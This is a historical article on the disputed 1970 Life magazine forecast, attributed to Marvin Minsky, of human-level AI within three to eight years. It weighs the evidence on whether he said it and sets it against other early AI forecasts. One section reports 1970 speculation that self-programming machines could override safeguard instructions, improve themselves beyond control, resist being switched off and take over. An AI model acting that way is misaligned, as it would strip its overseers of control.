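# Marvin Minsky's disputed 1970 forecast in Life magazine of human-level AI within three to eight years

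## What Life magazine printed in November 1970

*Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach, appeared in the American magazine Life on 20 November 1970. It quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. No such machine had appeared by late 1978. Minsky denied having said it, and the quotation became a standard example of a failed AI forecast. The quotation takes up four sentences of the eight-page article, much of which is about a robot that another laboratory had built.

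### Minsky, Shakey and the reporter

Minsky (1927–2016) trained as a mathematician. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969, according to MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*. In 1959 he and John McCarthy started a small AI group at MIT. Four years later the group joined Project MAC, which aimed to bring MIT's computer researchers into one community and had money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The group received roughly a third of the project's ARPA funding, according to *A Marriage of Convenience*, a student history of the group by Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001). Seymour Papert, whom Life also quotes, helped Minsky run the group. In 1970 it left Project MAC to form its own laboratory,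 so the affiliation that Life printed was at or near its end.

Charles Rosen conceived the robot Shakey, which Life spelled "Shaky", at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, and led the project with Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. Rosen recalled in a remark on the Computer History Museum's website that, after a month of looking for a good name, someone pointed out that the robot "shakes like hell and moves around".

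The proposal offered automata to the military for reconnaissance. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* dates it to 1964, while *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) dates it to January 1965. Rosen's own motive was scientific. He wanted a test bed in which vision, planning, learning and language understanding would have to work together. According to Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), ARPA sponsored the work from 1966 to 1972 through contracts with an Air Force development centre, NASA and the Army Research Office. The Robot Report, a trade publication, puts the funding at $750,000.

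Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top and touch sensors around the edge. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. A radio link connected it to a large stationary computer, whose programs kept a model of the surroundings, planned a sequence of actions to reach a given goal, and sent the commands. The SRI team simplified the surroundings to half a dozen rooms furnished with big geometric blocks, painted so that the camera could pick out their edges, and dark baseboards that helped Shakey correct its estimate of where it was. In a report that Nilsson later reprinted, the team wrote that the first step towards a general capability in vision was "very small indeed". The Life article appeared after the team completed the first full version of the system in 1969 and before it finished a more powerful one in 1971.

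Darrach was writing for the general readers of a mass-market weekly, whose cover story that week was about co-ed college dormitories. His article opens with a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot, Shakey, is too low to reach the block, so it finds a ramp, pushes it into place, rolls up and pushes the block off. Darrach thought the task would tax a lively four-year-old, and went on to imagine Shakey gathering rocks on the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Kuipers and colleagues, including Nilsson, remark that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". Darrach described Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but in the piece by Kuipers and colleagues, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum remembers a machine that did its modelling "slowly and laboriously" and probably never covered a kilometre in total.

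Researchers at the time were wary of this kind of language. An article on the MIT and SRI projects in the trade magazine Electronics (1967) reported that Minsky generally avoided the word "robot" because of its science-fiction associations and preferred to call his project a "visually controlled manipulator".

### The forecast, part by part

Darrach introduces Minsky on the second page, just after declaring that Shakey's computer "demonstrates that machines can think". He describes Minsky as a 42-year-old polymath who had "recently told me with quiet certitude" what follows. Minsky turned 43 that August, so if the age was right when the two men spoke, they spoke before then. All four sentences of the forecast are in quotation marks, and each uses "will" without "probably".

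The first sentence predicts "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Counted from publication, that means between November 1973 and November 1978; if the forecast was made in an interview in the summer of 1970, both dates would be a few months earlier. The forecast would be wrong if such a machine appeared in 1972, as well as if none existed by the end of 1978. A program that beat everyone at chess would not count, because the machine must have general intelligence. But a single machine in a single laboratory would be enough, since the sentence sets no condition on price or how many people could use it.

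The second sentence describes what the machine could do: "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". These are the most specific words in the forecast, and they make it much harder to satisfy. Greasing a car takes hands, eyes and knowledge of where to apply the grease, which rules out a machine that can only converse. Office politics requires guessing what colleagues want and what they are hiding. The last two items are vaguer, since telling a joke might mean repeating one or inventing one, and a fight might be verbal or physical. The forecast gives no standard for judging success at any item, though ordinary adults can do most of the list. The sentence describes one machine that can do all five things, so five separate programs that each did one would not satisfy it.

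The prediction that a machine would read Shakespeare looks especially ambitious next to what the same article reports two pages later. Shakey could handle about 100 words of written English, and Darrach writes that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language. That autumn Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary, who had a little lamb, had not had it for lunch. By the article's dates, the nursery-rhyme project would end in the autumn of 1972 and a machine that could read Shakespeare might follow a year later, but Darrach does not connect the two schedules.

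The third sentence of the forecast is a stronger claim than the first and does not follow from it. The forecast is that once the machine reaches average human intelligence, it "will begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", with no further invention by people needed. Average human beings also educate themselves, but slowly. Getting from ordinary intelligence to fantastic speed requires an extra premise, for instance that the machine runs faster than a brain or can rewrite its own programs, and the quotation doesn't include one. The closest is a passage five pages later about machines that design other machines, which is a different process from learning.

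According to the fourth sentence, the machine will reach "genius level" in "a few months", and a few months after that its powers will be "incalculable". If "a few" means three to six, it would reach genius level between early 1974 and the middle of 1979, and the last stage between the middle of 1974 and late 1979. Both stages together would take a year at most. Someone could check for genius, at least roughly, by comparing the machine with the most gifted people, but "incalculable" gives no threshold to check. Both stages require the human-level machine in the first sentence to educate itself, so without that machine the later claims can't be tested. Scoring the Life forecast therefore means scoring its first sentence by the standard in the second.

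### What other researchers told Darrach

Darrach writes that he smiled at his own "instant credulity", as if a clever piece of science fiction had taken him in, and then checked Minsky's forecast with other people who worked on AI. Many of them thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was "a common remark". That would have meant November 1985, seven years after the end of Minsky's window. But Darrach reports that they "all agreed that there would be such a machine", and that it could wipe out war and poverty and set off a third industrial revolution.

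This is a thin survey, since Darrach names nobody he asked and gives no numbers. "Such a machine" might mean the one with average intelligence or the one with incalculable powers, and a colleague could accept the first but not the second. "Give us 15 years" is also ambiguous, since it could be an estimate or a request for patience. Taken at face value, though, it means that many of Minsky's peers also expected such a machine but thought it would take two to five times as long as he predicted.

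Four pages later, Darrach reports that many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "a lot of cybernetic hoopla". He immediately discounts these sceptics, saying that most were hardware engineers "preoccupied with the mechanical operations of these machines". Other experts seriously doubted that circuits would ever reproduce "the finer psychic processes of the human mind", although they too expected computers to become autonomous.

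That second group is hard to reconcile with "all agreed", since a machine that tells jokes and plays office politics presumably needs some of the finer psychic processes. The two passages are consistent only if Darrach did not consult the doubters. His wording allows for this, because he had put the question to people "working on Artificial Intelligence" and describes the doubters as computer scientists and computer experts. In that case, the people who all agreed had already chosen to build thinking machines. The article does not mention the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI was impossible in principle. Kuipers and colleagues place him at the opposite extreme from Darrach in the debates of the time.

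### Control, the off switch and the "pets" remark

On the same page as the forecast, Minsky warns that "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities". The next several pages cover Shakey's workings, programs with simulated emotions, and a Stanford project by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Feigenbaum on programs that write programs. The article returns to the subject of control on the seventh page.

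Darrach has already argued that society is growing dependent on computers, and that governments, industry and the Pentagon will let them make more and more decisions. He asks what guarantee there is that the machines will consider human interests. He paraphrases Minsky as answering that there is none unless people provide it, which will be difficult because people cannot guarantee this for their own decisions. Programmers could make a supercomputer test each important decision for its value to human beings. But a machine able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled those instructions, even without malice.

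Darrach next attributes an argument to "the men at Project MAC", who reason that a computer able to program a computer will lead fairly soon to one that can design and build a far more intelligent successor, and so on without end. Darrach paraphrases this argument and names no individual, so the text doesn't support crediting it to Minsky personally. Darrach quotes only one sentence from Minsky here, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Darrach then says in his own voice that future computers may be too complex to monitor.

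Darrach then asks why people could not simply unplug the machine. Minsky replies that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He adds that the Russians are "only about three years behind us" and that a country that turned its system off would be "at their mercy". His reply rests on human dependence and rivalry and does not require a machine that resists. In Darrach's paraphrase, Minsky and Papert concluded that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival.

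The "pets" remark comes on the eighth and last page of text. Darrach introduces it by supposing, in his own words, that a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences might come to rank its efficiency above its ethical obligations, and could then destroy the social order or mankind. He then quotes Minsky. "Once the computers got control", Minsky says, "we might never get it back", and people would survive "at their sufferance". Minsky adds, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

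The remark therefore applies only if computers have already gained control, and even then it describes the lucky outcome. It gives no date. The passage uses "might" and "would", while the forecast uses "will" in every sentence, and Darrach begins his next paragraph by supposing that "no such catastrophe" occurs. Six pages separate the remark from the forecast of three to eight years. Nothing in the article connects the two, though a reader could reason that a machine with incalculable powers in 1979 would soon be in control.

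The layout made the two statements easier to conflate. Life printed the sentence about pets in large type at the top of the last page but left out the clause about computers having got control. At the top of the second page, it printed a line saying that computers "will be playing office politics", without a date or Minsky's name.

Near the end of the article, Darrach turns to the people in the Pentagon who, he says, were paying for most AI research. They funded both Minsky's work and Shakey through ARPA. "I have warned them again and again", Minsky tells him, "that we are getting into very dangerous country." He adds, "They don't seem to understand." Darrach does not say whom Minsky warned, when, or whether he meant the danger he dated to the 1970s. "Unable to affirm or deny the warnings I had heard at Project MAC", Darrach took them to Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, hoping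 for reassurance. Quillian hoped that people and machines would collaborate, but said that if it came to a choice, his loyalties would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

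## Did Minsky say it?

Minsky disowned the Life forecast in writing, apparently soon after the article came out, and was still disowning it a quarter of a century later. No recording or notes of his conversation with Darrach are known. The evidence is the article itself and a handful of recollections. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these from three books: Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, and *HAL's Legacy*, which contains an interview with Minsky. He was studying early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The quotations from those books below follow his extracts, which are short and sometimes trimmed.

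Muehlhauser's transcription is careful but contains a mistake. Life printed that the machine "will begin to educate itself", but he wrote that it "will be able to educate itself". The change is harmless, but it is noted here because the dispute is about exact words.

### The denials

The earliest testimony is Minsky's rebuttal, which is known only at second hand. According to McCorduck, he was "so exercised" by the article that he wrote "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Darrach's article contains nine separate quotations from Minsky, and McCorduck does not say which ones he denied. Crevier writes specifically that Minsky, on seeing the forecast in print, "vehemently denied having made it" and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck's book first came out in 1979 (Muehlhauser quotes the 2004 edition), so Crevier's account may rely on hers.

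The Life forecast could not have failed before late 1978. If Minsky wrote his rebuttal in the weeks after publication, he was not trying to escape a failed prediction, which is the most obvious cynical reading of his denial. The evidence for this early date is mainly Crevier's phrase about Minsky's reaction to seeing the statement in print, since the extract from McCorduck gives no date.

Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal. Web searches turn up neither the text nor any reply from Darrach or Life. This is only weak evidence that nothing survives, because a keyword search can easily miss the correspondence pages of Life's December 1970 issues and the newsletters that AI researchers circulated at the time, which are the most likely places to find a letter or a reply.

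Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, is the only other witness with first-hand knowledge of how Darrach worked. McCorduck says he spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told her that Darrach's sincerity had completely taken the team in, and that Darrach then wrote "as if he'd seen many things he never saw". Raphael said the team had "never demonstrated anything for him", because it was switching computer systems throughout his visit. He added that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". McCorduck writes, more harshly, that the AI community felt itself the victim of "outright lies".

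Raphael could speak with authority about SRI, but Minsky worked on the other side of the country, and nothing in the extract suggests that Raphael was present when Darrach interviewed Minsky. Darrach quotes nobody at SRI by name and includes only a few remarks from unnamed scientists there, so Raphael may have been passing on what colleagues elsewhere had told him when he complained of "many" invented or distorted quotations. He also grouped imaginary quotations with quotations out of context, which are words that somebody really spoke.

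The last denial came from Minsky himself. In an interview with David Stork in *HAL's Legacy* (MIT Press, October 1996), he said the quotation was "made up". By then the forecast had been wrong for nearly 18 years, and he had every reason to disown it. The interview shows that he kept to his story, but it is much weaker evidence than a denial from 1970. Memory is also unreliable over such periods. In a tribute written after Minsky's death, Stork recalled long conversations with him "around 1999", when he was working on the book, which had come out about three years earlier.

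### Errors in the article

Muehlhauser gives three examples of what he calls unquestionable errors in Darrach's article. The least serious is the misspelling "Shaky", which a reporter who heard the name in conversation would naturally write. The editors missed it too, since it also appears on the contents page of Life (1970). The misspelling suggests that Darrach relied more on conversation than on SRI's documents.

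The error "Ronald Turing" is more revealing. Darrach meant Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the theory of computation, and he was about right in dating Turing's proof to 33 years earlier. Almost any researcher in the article would have noticed the wrong first name, so the fact that it was printed suggests that nobody in the field read the text beforehand. If so, Minsky had no chance to correct his quotations.

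Muehlhauser's remaining example is the passage about the moon, which he calls an absurd exaggeration. He cites Crevier's comment that the real robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach did qualify the claim, writing that Shakey could work on the moon for months if "armed with the right devices" and programmed in advance. According to a magazine caption from around 1970, SRI's scientists thought machines like Shakey could someday explore dangerous places such as Mars. But Darrach left out the "someday", and he described Shakey laying plank bridges over crevices, although it had no arms.

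Darrach makes a similar claim about vision, writing that "merely by adding a few equations" the team could teach Shakey to recognise a familiar face every time. The team itself thought it had taken only a very small first step towards general vision. Here and in the moon passage, Darrach took a real line of research and described its distant goal as nearly within reach. If he was also responsible for the exaggeration in the forecast of human-level AI in three to eight years, it was of the same kind.

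### The ramp and the platform

Raphael's most damaging charge is that Darrach saw none of the events in his opening scene, which he describes as an eyewitness. Darrach writes that he hurried down the corridor behind the robot and got gooseflesh when it stopped to consider the platform, and he later refers to "the task I saw him perform".

The task was real. SRI photographs dated 7 October 1969, more than a year before the article, show Shakey getting to a box on a raised platform. The description accompanying them matches the main details of Darrach's, including the ramp. The Computer History Museum also gives "push the block off the platform" as an example of an instruction that Shakey understood. The order in Life has nearly the same wording, so the museum may have taken its example from the article, but the earlier photographs cannot have come from it.

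Raphael's explanation for the lack of a demonstration is also plausible. *A Mobile Automation* (Nilsson, 1969) describes a robot controlled by an SDS-940 computer. The next version used a PDP-10, and by the end of 1971 the team had replaced practically everything except the vehicle. The robot could well have been out of action for that work when Darrach visited. However, the dates of his visit and of the changeover are missing, and a visitor in late 1969 might have seen the old system working. The claim that there was no demonstration depends on Raphael's account.

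If he was right, Darrach probably learned about the task from photographs, film or conversation and wrote himself into the scene. Darrach also seems to have embellished it. Raphael objected specifically to the account of Shakey going down the hall and "hurrying from office to office", and the description with the 1969 photographs mentions no such search. This would be a serious breach of trust with readers, but a different one from inventing an achievement. It suggests that Darrach began with something true and made it more vivid. If he did the same with the Minsky interview, he more likely sharpened a real remark than invented the forecast. Either way, Darrach's word alone is not enough to establish that he saw or heard something.

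### The case for Darrach

There are reasons to believe Darrach. He put the forecast in quotation marks and wrote that Minsky had said it to him. He also reported that other researchers doubted its timetable, which he had little reason to do if he had invented the forecast to impress readers. But his check with those researchers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are anonymous and nobody has described being asked.

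Darrach had almost certainly talked to people at MIT. The article contains details that would be odd to make up, such as Papert's complaint about the lamb and Minsky's remark that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had modelled a problem-solving method on "the way Herb Simon's mind works". In the surviving reports of his denials, Minsky disputes what Darrach wrote but does not claim that the two never met.

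Darrach gives Minsky's age as 42, which is weak evidence of when they spoke. It suggests a meeting before Minsky's birthday (9 August, according to Wikipedia's *Marvin Minsky*) only if Minsky stated his age at the interview. Darrach could have copied the age from an older profile or got it wrong, as he did Turing's name. He also writes that Minsky and Papert began their nursery-rhyme project "this fall", so either he was in touch with MIT after the summer or someone had told him of the plan in advance. Darrach and Minsky may have spoken more than once. Even if the age is accurate and helps to date a meeting, it has no bearing on what Minsky said there.

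The witnesses against Darrach also had interests to protect. Minsky depended on money from ARPA, and the article portrayed him as complaining about the Pentagon. That was awkward in a national magazine, especially while the Mansfield Amendment was pushing the agency away from basic research. He also disliked sensational language about his field, as Electronics had reported three years earlier. He had reasons to repudiate the article in 1970 whether or not it quoted his forecast accurately. SRI had to deal with readers and sponsors who now expected a robot fit for the moon.

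McCorduck was close to the people she wrote about. *This Could Be Important* (2019), her memoir of her life among AI researchers, includes Feigenbaum in its dedication as the "dearest of friends". Darrach's answer to the charges, if he gave one, is missing. Not everyone connected with Shakey was as severe as Raphael. Nilsson and his co-authors later accused Darrach only of getting overexcited.

### Invention, distortion or regret

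Minsky reportedly denied the forecast as soon as he saw it and kept denying it, which would fit with Darrach having invented it. So would Raphael's complaint that the article quoted him saying things he had never said. The check with other researchers is harder to explain. Darrach would have had to invent that too, or else ask experts about a forecast he had made up, when any of them might have mentioned it to Minsky. Inventing the check would not be out of character for someone who described a demonstration he had not seen, but it would mean he fabricated more than the forecast.

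Darrach may also have attributed to Minsky words he had heard from someone else. In her memoir, McCorduck credits a version of the "pets" remark to Ed Fredkin, who was at MIT when he made it. She dates it to more than forty years before 2019, so he could have said it before or after the Life article. Fredkin may have been the source, he may have been repeating Minsky, or the joke may have been circulating in the laboratory. Although the "pets" remark is separate from the forecast, its uncertain origin is a reason for caution about every line Darrach attributes to Minsky.

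Another possibility is that Minsky gave a short timetable as a joke or with a condition attached, and Darrach left that out. Minsky could then have honestly denied making the forecast as printed, even if Darrach had taken it to other researchers in good faith. This would also fit Raphael's complaint about quotations out of context, and the way Darrach treated the moon and the ramp. Minsky later said that he had shared John McCarthy's view that success might take "from four to four hundred years". Without its second half, a remark like that would be close to the Life forecast, but the line is recorded only from years afterwards.

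There are also problems with the theory that Minsky was joking or that Darrach left out a condition. Darrach wrote that Minsky spoke with "quiet certitude", which does not sound like a joke, although he also described Minsky as smiling when he called the brain a computer made of meat. Darrach kept the "might" and the "if we're lucky" in the "pets" remark, so he did not always remove qualifications. In the 1990s Minsky said the quotation was "made up", which is a strong phrase for one that had only lost a condition, though after 26 years he may have forgotten what he said.

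The explanation least favourable to Minsky is that he said it much as printed and then regretted it. On this view the quotation and the check with colleagues were genuine, and Minsky promptly denied the remark because it looked reckless in a magazine. He may still have believed his denial, since people often forget exactly what they said. But Darrach would then have reported accurately on MIT while misleading his readers about SRI. The forecast would also have been far bolder than Minsky's published prediction in 1967 that AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Denying it in writing carried some risk too, because Darrach might have had notes and colleagues might have heard Minsky say similar things.

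The explanation that Darrach sharpened a real remark best fits what is known of his reporting. It is also the hardest to refute, because nearly any evidence short of a recording would be compatible with it. Darrach may instead have invented the forecast, or Minsky may have made it and later regretted it. The text of Minsky's rebuttal would narrow the choice. If he said in it what he had told Darrach, that would favour distortion. If he denied ever discussing a timetable, the choice would be mainly between invention and regret, and only Darrach's notes could settle it.

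## What Minsky and his contemporaries forecast elsewhere

Two forecasts from the decade before the Life article, one from 1961 and one from 1967, can be reliably attributed to Minsky. Muehlhauser quotes both. They show how optimistic Minsky was before he met Darrach and how soon he expected results.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said he was "very optimistic" about the work on getting machines to solve intellectual problems, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He named no year, but if he expected to live to 75, the remark covers the period up to 2002. Surpassing people is a higher standard than matching an average person, but Minsky said only that machines "may" do so.

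Minsky was more guarded in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field that he published in January of that year. He wrote that people were "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but went no further because his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring".

In a 1967 book, Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" machines would master all but a few "compartments of intellect" within a generation, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would by then be "substantially solved". A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, which gives a deadline between 1987 and 1997. The Life forecast gives a date between 1973 and 1978, at least nine years earlier.

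The two forecasts do not strictly conflict. "Within" sets only a latest date, so someone who expected the machine in the mid-1970s could truthfully have written Minsky's sentence in 1967, though it would have been an odd way to describe something six to eleven years off. The 1967 forecast also requires less. Researchers might substantially solve the problem of intelligence before anyone built a single machine with all the abilities of a person, and greasing a car may not count as a compartment of intellect.

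Minsky could have changed his mind between 1967 and 1970. He had already grown more confident once, moving from "may" to "I am convinced" and from a lifetime to a generation. To make the Life forecast, he would have had to bring his deadline forward by at least nine more years within those three years.

### His technical writing around 1970

If Minsky had changed his mind that much, his reports on his own laboratory might show it. The account of computer vision that he and Papert gave in their *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, suggests that he had not. They aimed for a system that could "approach the versatility of human vision" but gave no date for it. They called most past attempts at getting computers to analyse scenes "rather fruitless". Finding edges was "still a problem", they wrote. In one of their own test scenes, which consisted of three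 dull white cubes against a dark background, reflections, a crack and a spot of dirt all complicated the search for edges.

The document closest in time to the Life article is *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request dated December 1970, one month later. In it, Minsky and Papert said that AI techniques were generally quite advanced, by human standards, at puzzles, games and other self-contained tasks. On tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, they wrote, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Vision programs worked well only in artificially tidy scenes and could not yet cope with a desk littered with books, pens and telephones. The proposal's statement of objectives and strategy gives no date for human-level AI.

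The missing date is weak evidence, since a request for one year's funding hardly needed one, and Minsky had reason to be careful after the article came out. The proposal is also hopeful in places. He and Papert thought that the main difficulties in learning, vision and language clustered around "a few common centers", and someone who believed that could expect rapid progress once those few problems were solved. Their assessment of existing programs is harder to reconcile with the Life forecast. If Darrach quoted him accurately, Minsky said that a machine might be reading Shakespeare by 1973, then told his sponsors within months that programs could barely match a small child.

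### "Four to four hundred years"

In the 1990s interview in which he disowned the Life quotation, Minsky said he had "believed in realism". He summed up this view with John McCarthy's comment that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in "from four to four hundred years".

Someone who gives a range that wide is closer to admitting ignorance than to making a forecast. But much depends on how they spread probability across the range, as Muehlhauser remarks of McCarthy. If they thought the machine was equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait, they would give it about a 15% chance of arriving within eight years and a 50% chance of arriving within 40, by 2010. If they put nearly all the probability on the early years, their view would be very close to the Life forecast.

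The dates are a bigger difficulty, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky using the line is a 1981 article in which he credited it to McCarthy. The earliest record he found of McCarthy using it is from 1977. McCarthy said then that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and said it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 McCarthy reportedly gave the same range for domestic robots.

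McCarthy was uncertain even before those articles, and in the spring of 1972 he was already giving a range of five to five hundred years. In a memorandum of May 1973, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a programme likely to produce it "in a specific time". But he may have been much more hopeful in the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal, "then-plausible", of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy changed his mind at some point between 1963 and 1972, so his view in 1970 is uncertain. Minsky's view in 1970 is even less certain, because the evidence that he shared McCarthy's view begins in 1981.

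Looking back on the laboratory's early years in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* (1983), Minsky warned that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's" and that it showed "the ways things must have been" as much as how they were. He gave the interview about realism more than a decade after writing this. By 1983 he certainly took a long view, since he thought the problems already in sight "could fill another hundred years". But he remembered the early laboratory's atmosphere as one of "unbounded ambition and enthusiasm", which does not sound much like realism.

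### Good, Simon and the sceptics

Other prominent researchers also predicted dates. In 1959 the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it came within a century at all. That range is 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989.

In 1962 Good described a sequence of steps and guessed that they would all happen by 1978. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and at that point science would develop explosively. Good's sequence thus included a step from ordinary intelligence to "incalculable"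 powers, which the Life quotation lacks.

By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. He had defined this in 1965 as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good described a different endpoint each time, so his three dates are not one forecast that he kept postponing. His 1970 forecast is closest to the last stage of the one in Life, which would have come by about the end of 1979, while the earliest date in Good's range was 1984.

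Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant it that way. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

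This context leaves intact Simon's statement about what machines could technically do, because comparative advantage concerns who does which job most economically, and people can keep it in some jobs even when machines are better at all of them. The context does show that he expected people to still have plenty of work in 1980. Greasing cars and playing office politics, two of the abilities in the Life forecast, are close to the kinds of work he expected people to keep.

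Some of Minsky's contemporaries were sceptical. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that people and computers would work as partners for about 15 years before that happened, but said the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range much like McCarthy's. Licklider had taught Minsky psychology, and his later funding of computer research at ARPA led to Project MAC. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

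The forecasts differ in what they predict and in their lead times, the number of years between a forecast and the predicted date.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | 13–30 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines technically able to do any human work | By 1980 | Up to 20 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | By about 2002, if he lived to 75 | Up to about 41 |
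| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved | By 1987–1997 | Up to 20–30 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 14–34 |
| Life, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | 3–8 |

The dates forecast in Life were not outlandish. Anyone who still believed the forecast Good made in 1962 or the one Simon made in 1960 would have expected in 1970 to wait another eight or ten years. But Good had moved to a later date by then, and none of these forecasts supports a wait of only three years.

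### Michie's survey of 1972

Good, Simon and Minsky all chose to make predictions, so they may not have been typical. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines might come. The best evidence of what less outspoken researchers thought is a 1972 survey, which Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh reported in Nature in February 1973.

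Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the number of respondents at 63. Michie's figure is the one to use for the size of the poll. The lower number may count only those who answered the question about human-level AI, but Michie does not say so.

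That question asked how many years it would take to develop a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Respondents apparently chose from only five answers. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50 years (they total 101% because of rounding). The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace notes that this was a longer wait than the median in almost every survey since, though with so few options, some people who meant 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

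Muehlhauser took the percentages from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which presents Michie's results more clearly. Two of its four authors worked at SRI, where Shakey was built, and the paper describes machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

Darrach had reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among the researchers he consulted. In Michie's survey, no more than about a quarter of respondents could have held that view, and fewer still must have expected the machine within eight years. Darrach may still have reported accurately what he heard. If he spoke to a dozen people and three said 15 years, he could fairly have called the remark common. He asked people who worked on AI, while Michie's respondents included some who were only close to the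 field. Darrach also put Minsky's timetable to them first, and people who have just heard "three to eight years" may name a shorter period than people answering a questionnaire. Opinion could also have become less optimistic between 1970 and 1972.

A reader commenting on Grace's article adds that people with short timelines talk about them more and get more media attention, whereas Michie's respondents had not put themselves forward. A reporter looking for a story would tend to meet the same talkative minority.

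On the dangers of AI, Michie's respondents were closer to the views Life attributed to Minsky. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

Michie expected slower progress than the forecast of three to eight years implied. He thought that walking to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon, because anything might happen on the walk. He considered exploring Mars without human control only a little easier than the errand, and he wrote that building a vehicle able to do it would first require a ten-year research programme.

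### How far the Life forecast fits

Darrach said he was quoting a conversation, and Minsky was sometimes bolder in speech than in print. In 1961, the year he declined in print to guess about the future, he and McCarthy used a panel discussion to try to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful about computers. Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

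The exchange makes it easier to believe that Minsky said something startling to a reporter nine years later. If he thought the hardware was nearly good enough and only the right programs were missing, he could have imagined a breakthrough at almost any time. But even in debate he expressed doubt about his boldest suggestion, and Pierce complained that his bets had no dates. The Life forecast's optimism and its expectation that machines would overtake people are in character for Minsky. Its range of three to eight years is much shorter than any he is known to have published, since even the generation he allowed in 1967 would not have ended before about 1987.

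## How reviews of AI forecasts have used the quotation

People who study old AI forecasts usually want to know how far to trust new ones. If experts kept expecting human-level AI too early, readers have reason to add some years to experts' current predictions. The Life forecast suits that argument unusually well because it is short, specific, wrong and attributed to one of the field's founders. Those who cite it have varied widely in how carefully they treat its source.

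### Muehlhauser's review

Muehlhauser had encountered the view that AI is prone to repeated hype, and wanted to know whether to correct his own estimates for it. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed had he been forecasting at the time. He calls the result incomplete and non-systematic.

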